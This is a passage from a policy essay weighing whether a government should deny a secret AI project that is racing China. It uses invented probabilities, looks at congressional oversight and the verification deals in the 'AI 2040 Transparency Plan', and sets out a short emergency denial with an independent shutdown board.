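The argument compares the denied project with losing the race, but the right comparison is with an announced project. Suppose an announced project has a 70 percent chance of finishing first and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of having built a dangerous system without noticing. It then has a 63 percent chance of finishing first with a safe system. Suppose denying the project raises its chance of finishing first to 75 percent, but also raises the chance of an unnoticed danger to 20 percent because fewer people are checking. The chance of finishing first with a safe system then falls to 60 percent. In this example, denial helps only if it keeps the chance of an unnoticed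 danger below 16 percent.

These numbers are invented, and different ones would favour denial. But only the project's insiders could estimate the real ones, and they would be the people who wanted to keep it hidden. They also could not ask most of the outside experts who might correct them.

Denial would probably gain less time than its defenders hope, because China could detect the project's electricity use even if it could not be sure of the purpose. The government could brief the full intelligence committees without telling China anything, unless a member leaked the briefing. Defenders would have to explain why a hidden project that Congress knew about would lose the race.

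Finally, denying the project could make it harder to end the race by agreement. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* is built around a deal between the United States and China that requires neither side to trust the other. It discusses who should see each country's data centers and training runs, and how soon. American officials could negotiate such a deal privately while denying the project at home, but Chinese inspectors might then know more about it than most members of Congress.

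Necessity might excuse a much shorter denial. Suppose a government laboratory finds that its newest system is far more capable than anyone had planned for, and that the weights are on poorly guarded computers. For 30 days, officials deny that the system exists while they move the weights somewhere safer, but they tell the full intelligence committees on the first day. An independent board can order a shutdown, nobody trains the system further or uses it, and the government publishes an account on day 31. This would meet most of Pozen's conditions, because the aim is narrow, the emergency is real, and citizens could still decide what to do with the system. They would have little left to decide if the denial lasted until the project had won the race.
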